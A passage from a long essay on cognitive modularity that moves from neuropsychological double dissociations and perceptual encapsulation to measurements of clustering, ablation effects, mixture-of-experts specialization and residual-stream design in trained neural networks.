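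So opposite deficits can come from damage to a single set of connections. But Malharin and colleagues counted any simulated patient who did worse on one kind of word as having a disproportionate deficit, however small the gap. The gap is far larger in hospital patients such as PW, and Plaut's network is the better counterexample for those cases.

### The best explanation is not the only one

None of this would trouble neuropsychologists who never thought that double dissociations prove anything, which according to Davies is most of them. Shallice, however, complained in 1988 that colleagues had begun to treat explanations based on separate components as "almost having the force of a logical inference". The psychologist Max Coltheart, one of the method's strongest defenders, describes it as inference to the best explanation. A scientist lists the theories that could explain the evidence and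 prefers the one that explains it best, knowing that another may turn out to be right.

Davies expresses the probability part of this with Bayes' theorem. Let T₂ be the theory that there are two separate components, T₁ the theory that there is one system, and DD the observation of a double dissociation. Then

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)].

The last ratio is how much more likely T₂ was than T₁ before the new evidence, and the middle ratio is the strength of that evidence. Plaut's network shows that Pr(DD | T₁) is above zero, which is enough to disprove the claim that double dissociation is conclusive. Double dissociation would be no evidence at all only if a single system produced it as often as two components do.

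Davies could calculate Pr(DD | T₁) for one kind of network. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow had trained a single network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 copies, each missing a random 1 per cent of its connections. They counted an ability as intact if it stayed at or above 95 per cent of its original level, and as impaired if it fell to 50 per cent or below. In 126 copies, regular verbs such as "walked" were intact and irregular ones such as "went" were impaired. One copy showed the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen copies form a double dissociation is therefore 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. A network with a separate route for each kind of verb could easily produce double dissociations more often, but someone would have to build and damage one to find out.

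Teuber's original definition of double dissociation also required the two patients to have damage in different places, a condition that later neuropsychologists dropped. Davies argues that this condition can strengthen the case for separate components. It probably does so against counterexamples like Plunkett and Bandelow's network, where the damage is scattered at random. It doesn't help against Plaut's counterexample, because the opposite deficits there also came from damage in different places.

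The choice between explanations usually depends on other evidence, as the debate about reading shows. The patient KT could read all regular words and invented words, but only 47 per cent of irregular words such as "pint". WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Coltheart's model explains both cases with two routes from print to speech, one that looks up known words and one that applies spelling rules. A rival model also has two routes, one through meaning and one direct, but its direct route handles both irregular and invented words. Its supporters point out that trouble with irregular words often accompanies a loss of word meanings, which their model explains. Coltheart replies that some patients have lost meanings and still read irregular words well. The rival model's supporters attribute this to differences between people before their injuries,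 an explanation Coltheart calls unfalsifiable. Both sides accept the double dissociation but disagree about which parts explain it.

The selective loss of one ability can also fail to reveal components that do exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a case study in which researchers damaged a simple electrical system step by step. They concluded that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal what its modules are. Chater similarly concludes that each link between a deficit and a cognitive structure must be judged on its merits.

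Even when the inference succeeds, it may be less useful to an engineer than it seems. Coltheart's model describes parts of the mind, not brain tissue. When critics noted that no patient has lost one reading route completely and kept the other fully intact, Coltheart answered that this depends on how the brain represents the components, not on the model. That is a reasonable defence of a psychological theory, but it means that two components can be separate in Coltheart's sense even if no injury could ever remove one and leave the other untouched.

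### How the patients were chosen

In *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, the neuropsychologist Goldberg (1995) raises a different objection, that strong dissociations are rare and that researchers find them by sifting through large numbers of ordinary patients, whom they then ignore. Most brain damage produces weak dissociations, in which several related abilities decline to different degrees. A theory based on the rare strong cases will therefore describe a mind with sharp divisions, whether or not the mind has them.

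Goldberg thinks some of the exceptions may reflect the patient's life before the injury. Goldberg, a native Russian speaker who moved to the United States as a young adult, loses English words for household utensils and Russian words for scientific ideas when tired. Goldberg also never learned the names of fish and flowers in either language. If Goldberg had a stroke, a neuropsychologist might report these gaps as remarkable selective deficits. Goldberg compares general damage to a flood, which covers the valleys of a landscape and leaves the peaks dry. Such damage makes modest differences in skill look like all-or-nothing losses.

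Defenders explain the rarity of clean cases by arguing that injuries are seldom confined to one component. Stroke damage follows blood vessels, so few strokes will hit one component and miss its neighbours. Goldberg anticipates this reply and objects that it assumes everyone's brain is organized alike. Both sides expect clean cases to be rare, so their rarity can't show which side is right. It would help to know how often a given deficit follows damage to a given place, which is roughly what Goldberg asks for. Patterson and Plaut make the related proposal that researchers study series of patients instead of single cases and pay attention to which abilities fail together.

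Davies's figure of 1.3 in a million applies to two copies picked at random, but neuropsychologists look for unusual cases. A researcher who examined 1,000 of Plunkett and Bandelow's damaged copies would have about a 7 per cent chance of finding one that had lost regular verbs and kept irregular ones, and would almost certainly find one with the opposite deficit. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single copy out of 13,720, but it suggests how much a search for interesting cases can weaken the evidence. The dissociation between concrete and abstract words had the same weakness, because when Plaut and Shallice wrote, CAV was the only known patient of this type to read abstract words better.

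The flood does not explain every case. It can only exaggerate existing differences, and healthy adults can repeat two digits, which KF failed to do. It also seems unlikely to explain global aphasia, since few people are much better at chess than at speaking. The objection is strongest against fine distinctions that depend on one or two patients, and weakest where many patients lose the same broad ability. It matters much less for artificial networks, because a researcher can damage thousands of copies of the same network and report every result.

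Goldberg proposes instead that function changes gradually with position across the cortex. Damage near the visual areas at the back of the left hemisphere can leave a patient able to describe an object but unable to recognize it by sight, although the patient can still recognize it by touch. Damage near the touch areas does the reverse. Damage at places between the two disrupts the combination of sight and touch. On this view, two lesions disrupt similar abilities if and only if they are close together. Location would then be an excellent guide to what a piece of cortex does, and double dissociations between distant places would be easy to find, but no borders would divide the cortex into components.

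### Does a separate component keep outside information out?

Even if a patient's deficit reveals a separate component with its own job, that component may still use information from anywhere while it works. Similarly, the people who make the publisher's wall calendar could all leave without harming any other product, yet they search the whole archive for pictures. Lesion studies cannot detect this kind of access because they show only which abilities survive a change to the machinery. To test for encapsulation, researchers leave the machinery alone and change what the person knows or senses.

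The Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists in people who know that the lines are equal, is the standard evidence that perception is encapsulated from what a person knows. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that susceptibility to the illusion varies. Adults in Western cultures are more susceptible than adults elsewhere, some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune, and children are usually more susceptible than adults of the same culture. The surroundings people grow up in therefore seem to affect how their visual system estimates length.

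The defenders' reply is convincing, because years of experience could shape the process without giving it access, while it works, to what the person currently believes. But the illusion shows only that knowing the lines are equal does not affect this one process. Other things the person knows or hears might still affect it.

In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and many of them hear "da" because of what they see. If an auditory component handles speech, it is using information from outside hearing. Defenders of encapsulation answer that the component is for speech, which people take in through the eyes as well as the ears, so lip movements are among its proper inputs. This is plausible because lip movements and sounds carry information about the same utterance. But these defenders are redrawing the component's boundary after seeing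 the result, and if they could always do that, no experiment would count against encapsulation.

That reply is much harder to make for the double-flash illusion, in which people who see one flash accompanied by two beeps report seeing two flashes. Flashes and beeps have no common subject matter comparable to speech, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no plausible candidate for a single specialized system that takes in both. A defender can still say that the influence came from another sense, not from the person's beliefs or wishes. Philosophers call a process *cognitively impenetrable* if beliefs and wishes cannot influence it directly. Every encapsulated process is cognitively impenetrable, but the reverse is not true. Defenders who claim only impenetrability can still hold that perception is independent of reasoning, but they have to give up the claim that each sense is independent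 of the others.

Speech also lets researchers test whether beliefs affect perception. When researchers replaced the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough, listeners still heard the complete word, an effect called phoneme restoration. Listeners seem to have used their understanding of the sentence to supply the missing sound, but the speech component may instead have its own dictionary. "Legislatures" is the only English word that fits, so the component could fill the gap without using the sentence's meaning.

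The dictionary doesn't explain the result of a second experiment. Listeners heard a sentence in which the "-eel" was on either the axle or the orange. They heard "wheel" when the sentence contained "axle" and "peel" when it contained "orange". Both "wheel" and "peel" are in the dictionary, so the rest of the sentence must have determined which one they heard. A defender could add that the dictionary links words that often occur together, such as "wheel" and "axle". One could test this with a story that no stored link would cover, such as one in which a child has fitted an orange to a toy cart as a wheel. If listeners then heard "the wheel is on the orange", the component would have to be using their understanding of the story.

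These experiments suggest that encapsulation comes in degrees, with perception open to some information and closed to other information. They also show that separateness is weak evidence of encapsulation. People can lose language while keeping much of the rest of their thinking, yet language processing seems to draw on the surrounding sentence and perhaps on general understanding.

### Modules without encapsulation

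One response is to drop the requirement that modules be encapsulated. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), the anthropologist Clark Barrett and the psychologist Robert Kurzban argue for defining a module by its *functional specialization*. On their definition, a module is a mechanism that evolved to do a particular job and that accepts information only in certain formats. This is stricter than the ordinary sense of specialization, which does not require that natural selection shaped the mechanism for its job. But a module need not be fast, automatic or closed to outside information, as Fodor's typical modules are.

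Barrett and Kurzban's objection to encapsulation starts from how people imagine a module, as a pipe that information enters at one end and can't enter along the sides. If a mechanism can instead take in information at any stage, it becomes hard to distinguish input from interference. Barrett and Kurzban prefer to ask how much of the mind's information a mechanism can reach, and which of that information it can process. For example, a system that judges how often things happen might search the entire mind but process only information in the form of frequencies.

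Barrett and Kurzban have good reasons to expect mechanisms specialized for particular problems. A system that tries to draw every possible inference from what it knows will never finish, so it helps to have mechanisms with a limited scope. Organisms also face many different problems, and a separate mechanism for each is likely to work better than one for all. Neither reason depends on encapsulation, so Barrett and Kurzban can extend modularity to reasoning and decision making, which Fodor excluded.

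The new definition makes "the mind is modular" much easier to defend. The double-flash illusion and the "-eel" sentences were evidence against Fodor's modules but not against Barrett and Kurzban's, because Barrett and Kurzban say that a system can lack one of Fodor's features and still be modular. They even consider it unhelpful to ask whether a system is modular, since every system in the brain carries out some specific task. They think it is more useful to ask how each system processes information. This is sensible advice for a psychologist who wants to know what to look for.

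But the claim now implies much less independence. Barrett and Kurzban's examples of modular structures in the body include the skin, the liver and the aorta. Each evolved for certain jobs, and a doctor can learn a lot by asking what those jobs are, but the rest of the body can't survive without an aorta. Similarly, if a mechanism can use any information in the mind, a change anywhere in the mind may alter what the mechanism does. A definition without encapsulation therefore gives up what Fodor valued in modules, that scientists could study them in isolation. This is not a flaw in Barrett and Kurzban's theory, which was never meant to show that minds have separable parts, but it is a problem for anyone who defends modularity in their sense and then expects the independence of Fodor's.

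### What each inference would allow

If double dissociations always revealed separate components, anyone who wanted to remove one of the two abilities could expect to find a part whose removal would spare the other. That would not guarantee that any third ability was spared. The patients HM and KF show that digit span and the formation of new long-term memories can each be impaired without the other, but showing that either can be lost without harm to anything else would require testing every other ability.

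If a part serves only one ability, the other ability will survive even when that part is completely destroyed. A single selective deficit doesn't guarantee this, as Plaut's network shows. When Plaut and Shallice removed 20 per cent of the connections from letters to intermediate units, the network read about twice as many concrete words as abstract ones. When they removed 70 per cent, it read 7.4 per cent of the concrete words and 1.5 per cent of the abstract ones, so little of either ability remained. Researchers can run this test on artificial networks by increasing the damage, which neurologists can't do to patients.

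If separate components were also encapsulated, an inspector could test each one in isolation. Its responses to all its possible inputs would show how it responds inside the whole system, even after the system has learned something new elsewhere. Without encapsulation, a component can pass every test in isolation and still behave differently inside the system. For example, testing a listener's speech system on single words would not reveal that "orange" at the end of a sentence can change the sound the listener hears several words earlier.

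## Which kinds of modularity are found in trained AI networks?

Researchers can inspect every connection in an artificial network and switch off any part of it, so they can look for some kinds of modularity more directly than neuroscientists can. Standard networks have no anatomical modularity within a layer, and the image networks researchers have measured are usually only slightly more clustered than chance. Large language models show much clearer signs of functional modularity. The best evidence for encapsulation so far is the way the networks are built.

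### Neighbours by accident

In a standard layer, every unit receives signals from the layer before and sends signals to the layer after. Suppose an engineer swaps the third unit with the ninetieth and moves all their connections with them. Every signal still reaches the same units as before, so the network gives the same output for every input. In symbols, a network with one hidden layer computes

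y = W₂ σ(W₁x),

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of connection strengths (weights), and σ is the rule that turns the signal a unit receives into its activity. If P is a table that reorders the units, then

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x),

because σ treats all units alike and PᵀP cancels out. A layer of 256 units has about 10⁵⁰⁷ orderings that all compute the same thing, and training has no reason to prefer one in which related units are neighbours. Two units that are next to each other in the file have no more in common than two people on the publisher's fifth floor, where the company assigned desks by lottery.

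Signals pass through a network's layers in a fixed order. In the language models that Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, different abilities mostly shared layers instead of occupying separate ones. The units that mattered most for grammar, mathematics, physical reasoning and social reasoning were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Only the grammar units were also common in early layers.

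Networks develop spatial clusters if their designers give the units positions and penalize long connections during training. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues did this with small networks whose units they placed in a three-dimensional box. The networks became modular in their connections, and units with similar functions ended up close together. In the same year Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark used a similar penalty in networks that learned simple formulas, and the separate parts of a formula often appeared as separate groups of units. Their training method also occasionally swapped the positions of units within a layer, which can shorten connections without changing the network's output.

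TopoLM, a later language model, is trained with a different spatial objective. Its units lie on a grid, and training rewards neighbours whose activity rises and falls together. This comes close to rewarding clusters of similar units directly. Han and colleagues mention a more recent model of this type with units selective for different kinds of reasoning, but note that nobody tested whether those sets of units overlap or whether the model needs them.

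These networks support the explanation that brain modules arise from pressure to limit wiring, since adding a penalty for wiring produces the clusters. They are poor evidence about ordinary networks, which don't have that penalty.

### How clustered are the connections?

Reordering the units doesn't change which ones are connected, so a network without anatomical modularity can still have connectivity modularity. The best-known measurements come from a Berkeley group whose work Ngo drew on to define a modular network. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated each unit as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge. They then used an algorithm to divide the network into 12 clusters.

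They scored the result with a measure called n-cut instead of Q:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ).

For each cluster Xᵢ, the top of the fraction is the total strength of the edges that leave the cluster, and the bottom is the total strength of the edge ends attached to its units. In the network of two triangles joined by one edge, each triangle has seven edge ends, one of which belongs to the edge that leaves. The n-cut is therefore 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connections that leave it, here 14 per cent, so a low n-cut means strong clustering.

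If someone divided a large network into 12 equal clusters without looking at the connections, about 92 per cent of the connection strength would leave each cluster. The algorithm can find clusters with a slightly lower share even in a network with random weights, for the reason Guimerà and colleagues gave. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The table converts some of their results into shares.

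| Network | Share leaving a cluster, trained | Share leaving a cluster, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| The same, 90% of connections removed | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| The same, trained with dropout, 90% removed | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| VGG, small photographs | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| The same, trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights, 90% removed | 51.1% | 66.6% |
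| VGG-16, large photographs | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Inception-V3, large photographs | 24.2% | 24.5% |

VGG and Inception are convolutional networks for recognizing images. Dropout is a training method that switches off random units at each step, so the network can't rely too much on any of them. Pruning, which removes the weakest connections, is common in research on smaller and faster networks, but most networks keep all their connections.

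The unpruned digit networks were more clustered than all of their shuffled copies, but only by about one percentage point. VGG-16 was reliably more clustered than its copies, by about three points, but almost two thirds of its connection strength still ran between clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, called its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Samu and colleagues divided the human cortex into 13 groups, and about 40 per cent of connections run between them. That figure ignores connection strength, so it is only roughly comparable with the one for VGG-16.

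Inception-V3 has a much lower share than the cortex, but shuffling its weights barely changes that share. Its designers built it from blocks with parallel branches, which the shuffled copies keep. Depth probably contributes too. Most layers connect only to adjacent layers, so a run of neighbouring layers can form a cluster wherever one draws the boundaries, as a stretch of Guimerà's ring can.

The fourth row shows that training doesn't always increase clustering. A VGG network trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights was far less clustered than its shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues found similar results in several small convolutional networks and concluded that penalties on the weights had irregular effects.

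Where clustering rose, learning seems to have caused it. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random dots with random labels. The networks could not memorize the labels, and their clustering stayed at the level of an untrained network. When they reduced the set to 3,000 images and trained without dropout, all ten networks memorized it, and after pruning each was more clustered than all of its shuffled copies.

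It is less clear why learning has this effect. One experiment used pictures of two digits side by side. When the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, networks were clearly more clustered than their shuffled copies. When the two digits were always the same, the difference was smaller. This fits the idea that clusters form when a network has to compute two separate things. Similarly, the two modules in Béna and Goodman's network specialized more when their digits were unrelated.

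In a second experiment, networks had to recognize digits in some pictures and count vertical lines in others. Their clustering scores fell between those of networks trained only on digits and networks trained only on lines. If different tasks produced different clusters, the networks trained on both should have scored higher than either.

Engineers can also impose clusters from the start. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned the units of a new network to ten groups, then strengthened the connections within groups and weakened those between them. After ordinary training and pruning, 48 per cent of the connection strength in the digit networks ran between clusters, compared with 74 per cent without this step, and accuracy did not fall. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks. Because the groups were assigned before training, they can't have formed around functions, although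 training may have given them functions later.

All of this work was on networks that classify images, and the paper left open whether the results hold for other kinds of network. The clustering found in VGG-16 may not appear in a language model, whose layers are connected differently.

### Which parts does a task need?

An engineer who wants to remove an ability from a network needs functional modularity, but can't see it directly in the weights. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* argues that, in both brains and artificial networks, functional modules can be detected only in how a set of neurons behaves, and that no explicit pressure forces them to emerge.

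An early method looked for the weights, rather than the units, that a task needs. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network on several tasks and froze its weights. They then trained a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed, to keep as few weights as possible while the network still performed one of the tasks. The remaining weights were the module for that task. To test whether only that task needed them, the researchers inverted the mask, which removed the module and kept everything else. If so, the rest of the network should still perform the other tasks but fail at this one. When the same operation was needed twice, common types of network often learned it again in different weights instead of reusing a module, which makes an ability much harder to remove.

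Studies of language models have mostly borrowed their methods from brain research. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a localizer, a standard comparison for finding the language areas in a person's brain with a scanner. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and picked the units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the strings. In a model with 131,072 units, the top 1 per cent is 1,311 units.

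After the researchers switched off that 1 per cent, five models that had correctly continued "The quick brown fox" produced nonsense. Switching off an equal number of random units left the continuation almost unchanged. Across ten models, removing even the top 0.125 per cent clearly reduced scores on language tests, while removing random units had very little effect. When ranked by how strongly the selected units responded to them, grammatical sentences, scrambled words and invented words also fell in much the same order as they do for the language areas of the human brain.

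This shows that the units are important for language, but not that they are used only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't perform any task given in words. People with global aphasia can show their reasoning without words, but the models in this study took only text as input.

The same method gave mixed results for reasoning. The researchers looked for units for demanding mental work by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for units for social reasoning by comparing stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Only three of ten models had demanding-work units that were specifically important for hard mathematics problems, and four had social-reasoning units that were specifically important for questions about beliefs.

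Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of these two localizers in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, with more discouraging results. In 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, they switched off the 1 per cent of units that the localizer ranked highest, and compared the damage with that from removing random units or the lowest-ranked ones. Removing the highest-ranked units did no more damage than removing the others, and on one set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more. The units that the arithmetic localizer picked out also mattered more for social tasks than those the social localizer picked out.

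Language models may still have separate machinery for social or mathematical reasoning that the method failed to find. A localizer finds units that are more active in one condition than another, but those units may not influence the answer. Brain scans have the same weakness. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that their stimuli were too narrow, with only ten stories of each kind, and that they may have looked at the wrong units.

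### Forty-six tasks and four kinds of thinking

Han and colleagues chose units by their influence on the answer, not just by their activity. They used six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on mathematics, logic and code, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They chose these four groups because each draws on a different network of brain regions in people.

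Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every neuron *i* in certain layers, they calculated

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative) × gradientᵢ.

Here *zᵢ* is the neuron's activity, and the gradient measures how much a small change in it would alter the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two problems and the answer depends on its response. For each task, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

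They measured the overlap between the sets of neurons for two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks from the same group and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different groups. An algorithm that sorted the tasks using only these overlaps nearly recovered the four groups.

The overlap figures make the division look sharper than it is. If two sets are the same size, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means they share about 23 per cent of their neurons, so even two tasks of the same kind have mostly different top neurons. An overlap of 3.0 per cent means they share about 6 per cent, which is small but about sixty times what one would expect from sets chosen at random. Some neurons are evidently important for many kinds of task.

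To test what the neurons do, Han and colleagues disabled the top neurons for one task and measured accuracy on another. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks.

| Neurons disabled | Average drop on other tasks of the same kind | Average drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | less than 0.5 points |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
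| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

This is much better evidence of functional modularity than a pair of unusual patients. The researchers tested every pair of tasks, got similar results in all six models, and found the same pattern when they disabled more or fewer neurons. After they disabled language neurons, a model made grammatical errors but its reasoning stayed largely intact. After they disabled neurons for physical reasoning, it reached wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences.

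The researchers disabled a neuron by giving it the activity it would have had on the alternative version of the problem, so a neuron that responds equally to both versions was unaffected. For example, a neuron that responds to addition in general would respond equally to "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and the test could underestimate how much arithmetic depends on it. This would be a serious weakness if it were the only test, but the researchers got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average activity.

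The format of the tasks may explain some of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, two solved examples followed by a third case, so neurons that help with the template would count as shared. Han and colleagues checked that similar wording did not account for the overlaps. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, and found only a broad division between language and everything else. If the format or vocabulary of the tasks had produced all four groups, GPT-2 would probably have shown them too.

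Their result for language seems to contradict that of AlKhamissi and colleagues, who found that a model without its language units could do nothing. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as language. The earlier study compared sentences with gibberish, which would pick out units involved in understanding any sentence. Six of the eight language tasks in the later study test fine points of grammar, such as whether "the keys" should take "is" or "are", which a model doesn't need to work out to solve "86 + 15". The later study also scored neurons at the last position before the answer, where the model has already processed most of the question.

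So the dissociation is between reasoning and applying rules of grammar, and it is less clear that anyone could remove a model's language and leave its thought intact. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a broader division, between knowledge of language itself and the abilities needed to use it. They found some degree of separation, according to Han and colleagues.

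The last row of the table matters most for Ngo's proposal, because deception depends on working out what others believe. Disabling the top neurons for one social task reduced accuracy on the others by only 7.9 points, so most of the ability remained. A larger intervention might remove more, but removing an ability is harder than showing that some neurons contribute to it.

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems, since it appears both in brains and in networks that have no energy penalty for active neurons. They propose that separate sets of neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, both while the system works and while it learns. That is plausible, and it answers part of the objection that brain modules exist only because biological wiring and activity use a lot of resources. But the study found specialization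 and a good deal of functional modularity, so the resemblance to the brain is so far only in what the parts do. It did not measure whether the neurons for each kind of task are densely connected to one another, and those neurons are mixed together in the same layers.

### Communities that share skills instead of wires

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found less modularity in language models. They studied three models from the Llama family with about 7 billion parameters each. By "modules" they mean the tables of weights that make up a model, each containing millions of weights.

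To connect modules with skills, they had ChatGPT list the skills required by each question in 174 multiple-choice question sets. They then pruned a copy of the model for each set and recorded which modules kept most of their weights. Two modules had a strong link if they were important for the same skills. An algorithm used these links to group the modules into communities.

The links between modules measure shared use, much as functional connectivity in the brain measures shared activity. Two modules can have a strong link without exchanging any signals, and a module that nearly every task needs will have strong links to many others. The communities are therefore evidence about specialization but provide little evidence about wiring.

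Each community of modules had its own mixture of skills, but when skills were grouped by the modules they use, the groups did not match categories from psychology such as memory or social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues then trained the models further on particular skills, varying which modules the training changed. Training the community that matched a skill gave no clear advantage over training a random set of modules of the same size, and training all the modules gave the highest accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialized parts rely heavily on one another.

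This need not contradict Han and colleagues, who found neurons for different kinds of task side by side in the same layers. A module that contains neurons for grammar, arithmetic and social reasoning will look unspecialized as a whole. The training test also shows only that many parts of a model can learn a skill about equally well. The model may still rely on particular parts for a skill it already has, which is what the ablations test.

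However, if many parts of a network can learn a skill, further training may restore a removed ability. Ngo hoped to cut out a module and then retrain the network without bringing back the unwanted trait, but this result suggests that other modules could learn the trait if the training rewarded it.

### What do the experts in a mixture of experts specialize in?

Many recent language models have parts that their designers separated in advance. In mixture-of-experts models, these parts are subnetworks called experts, and a router divides the tokens (words or pieces of words) among them. Designers adopted this method mainly for efficiency, rather than to create specialists in subjects such as law or chemistry. Han and colleagues explain that a model with many experts uses only some of its parameters for each token.

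Mistral AI's model Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and sends each token to two of them. When the company checked which experts handled papers on biology, philosophy and other subjects, it found no obvious pattern by topic. The router responded more to form, and often sent the indentation in code to the same experts. The Allen Institute for AI later found more specialization by subject in its own model OLMoE, which has 64 smaller experts per layer. Some received far more than an equal share of tokens from scientific papers or from code.

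The difference suggests that specialization depends on the design, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute it to the number of experts alone. Designers also usually penalize a router for sending much more input to some experts than to others, which makes an expert less likely to handle only a rare subject.

A record of which tokens an expert receives is evidence of specialization only. To establish functional modularity, researchers would have to remove the expert and find that one ability disappears while the others survive. This test is easy to run on a mixture-of-experts model because each expert's weights are already separate, but that separation makes a positive result more likely only if the router has also divided the work by ability. Some researchers now train experts to match the divisions of the human brain. Han and colleagues report that this made models easier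 to interpret and steer without reducing their reasoning performance.

### A stream that every layer shares

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose design bears directly on encapsulation. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in one common model with 32 blocks of layers. This list is often called the *residual stream*. Each block calculates something from the stream and adds its result:

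x₁ = x₀ + f₁(x₀), x₂ = x₁ + f₂(x₁), and so on.

Here x₀ represents the token, and f₁ and f₂ are what the first and second blocks compute. Each block also draws on the streams of earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. The model predicts the next token from the final stream. Blocks pass results to one another only through these streams. A result from the third block stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it, so the tenth and thirtieth blocks can both use it.

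Each part of a transformer can read whatever earlier parts have added to a shared stream of information, so nothing in the design prevents a part that handles grammar from using what earlier parts computed about the speaker's intentions. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model is no more isolated, because the stream it receives already contains whatever attention has gathered from the earlier text.

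A part of the network doesn't necessarily use everything it can read from the stream. A neuron responds to a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, so it detects only one pattern and ignores any information that doesn't change that sum. Barrett and Kurzban's distinction between the information a mechanism can reach and the information it can process applies well here, because the stream gives later parts wide access while the weights determine what each part responds to. Training might produce a part that ignores nearly everything except its own subject. Such a part would be encapsulated in practice, even though the design doesn't require it.

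The design does impose two firm limits. The processing of a token can't use later tokens, and a block can't use the results of later blocks for the same token. The second limit is less restrictive in a model that writes out its reasoning. Each word the model writes becomes an input to the first block, so conclusions that the last block reached can influence the early blocks.

The ablation studies show which tasks need certain neurons, but not what information those neurons use, so they do not test for encapsulation. A suitable test would resemble those psychologists use on people. For example, a researcher could identify the neurons that choose between "is" and "are", then tell the model that a character speaks a dialect in which plural nouns take "is". If the model completed the character's sentences in that dialect and the activity of those neurons changed, they would be using what the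 model had learned about the character. If only later neurons changed and overrode the grammar neurons, the grammar neurons might be encapsulated.

The shared stream also affects how to interpret ablations. AlKhamissi and colleagues switched off units at the output of each block, which are positions in the stream itself. Every later block reads from those positions, so the damage can spread to abilities that never depended on the missing information. Han and colleagues disabled neurons inside the blocks, where each neuron makes only one contribution to the stream. That may be another reason their ablations were more selective.

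### Do the clusters match the functions?

Testing whether two kinds of modularity go together requires measuring both in the same network. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, using image networks like those in the earlier clustering study. They grouped units by their weights or by correlations in their activity, then split each cluster by layer. They disabled each resulting group and compared the damage with that from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

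The Fisher statistic shows whether unusually many clusters do more damage than the random groups. It is the average of −log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is a cluster's rank among the random groups, with values near 0 for the most damaging. It would be 0.98 if clusters were no different from random groups. A second measure compares the damage from a typical cluster with the average for random groups. The table gives the results for clusters based on weights across the whole network, with the second measure converted into an approximate ratio.

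| Network | Fisher statistic (chance = 0.98) | Damage from a typical cluster, relative to a random group |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.3 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 1.29 | 0.7 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.5 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 2.54 | 1.5 |
| ResNet18, large photographs | 1.42 | 0.9 |

Every network had unusually many important clusters, but in three of the five, the typical cluster was less important than a random group. This can happen if the algorithm finds a few clusters that matter a lot and many that matter very little. Clusters are therefore useful for deciding where to look first, as Hod and colleagues recommend, but an arbitrary cluster may not be worth examining.

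The researchers also checked whether disabling a cluster harmed recognition of some kinds of object much more than others, since a cluster can be important because everything depends on it. On average, clusters were less selective than random groups. In VGG-16, disabling a typical cluster did about one and a half times as much damage as disabling a random group, but the damage was spread more evenly over the kinds of object. Such a cluster is like the publisher's typesetters, whose absence would affect every book.

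The clusters may still have a different kind of function, such as detecting fur, which would help the network recognize many animals. To look for such functions, Hod and colleagues generated the image that most strongly excited each group of units. If one image can excite a whole group, the units in it probably respond to related features. In two large networks, the images generated for weight-based clusters excited those clusters roughly 10 to 20 per cent more than the images generated for random groups excited those groups. Clusters based on activity sometimes scored much higher, but this is less surprising because the algorithm had grouped their units by correlated activity.

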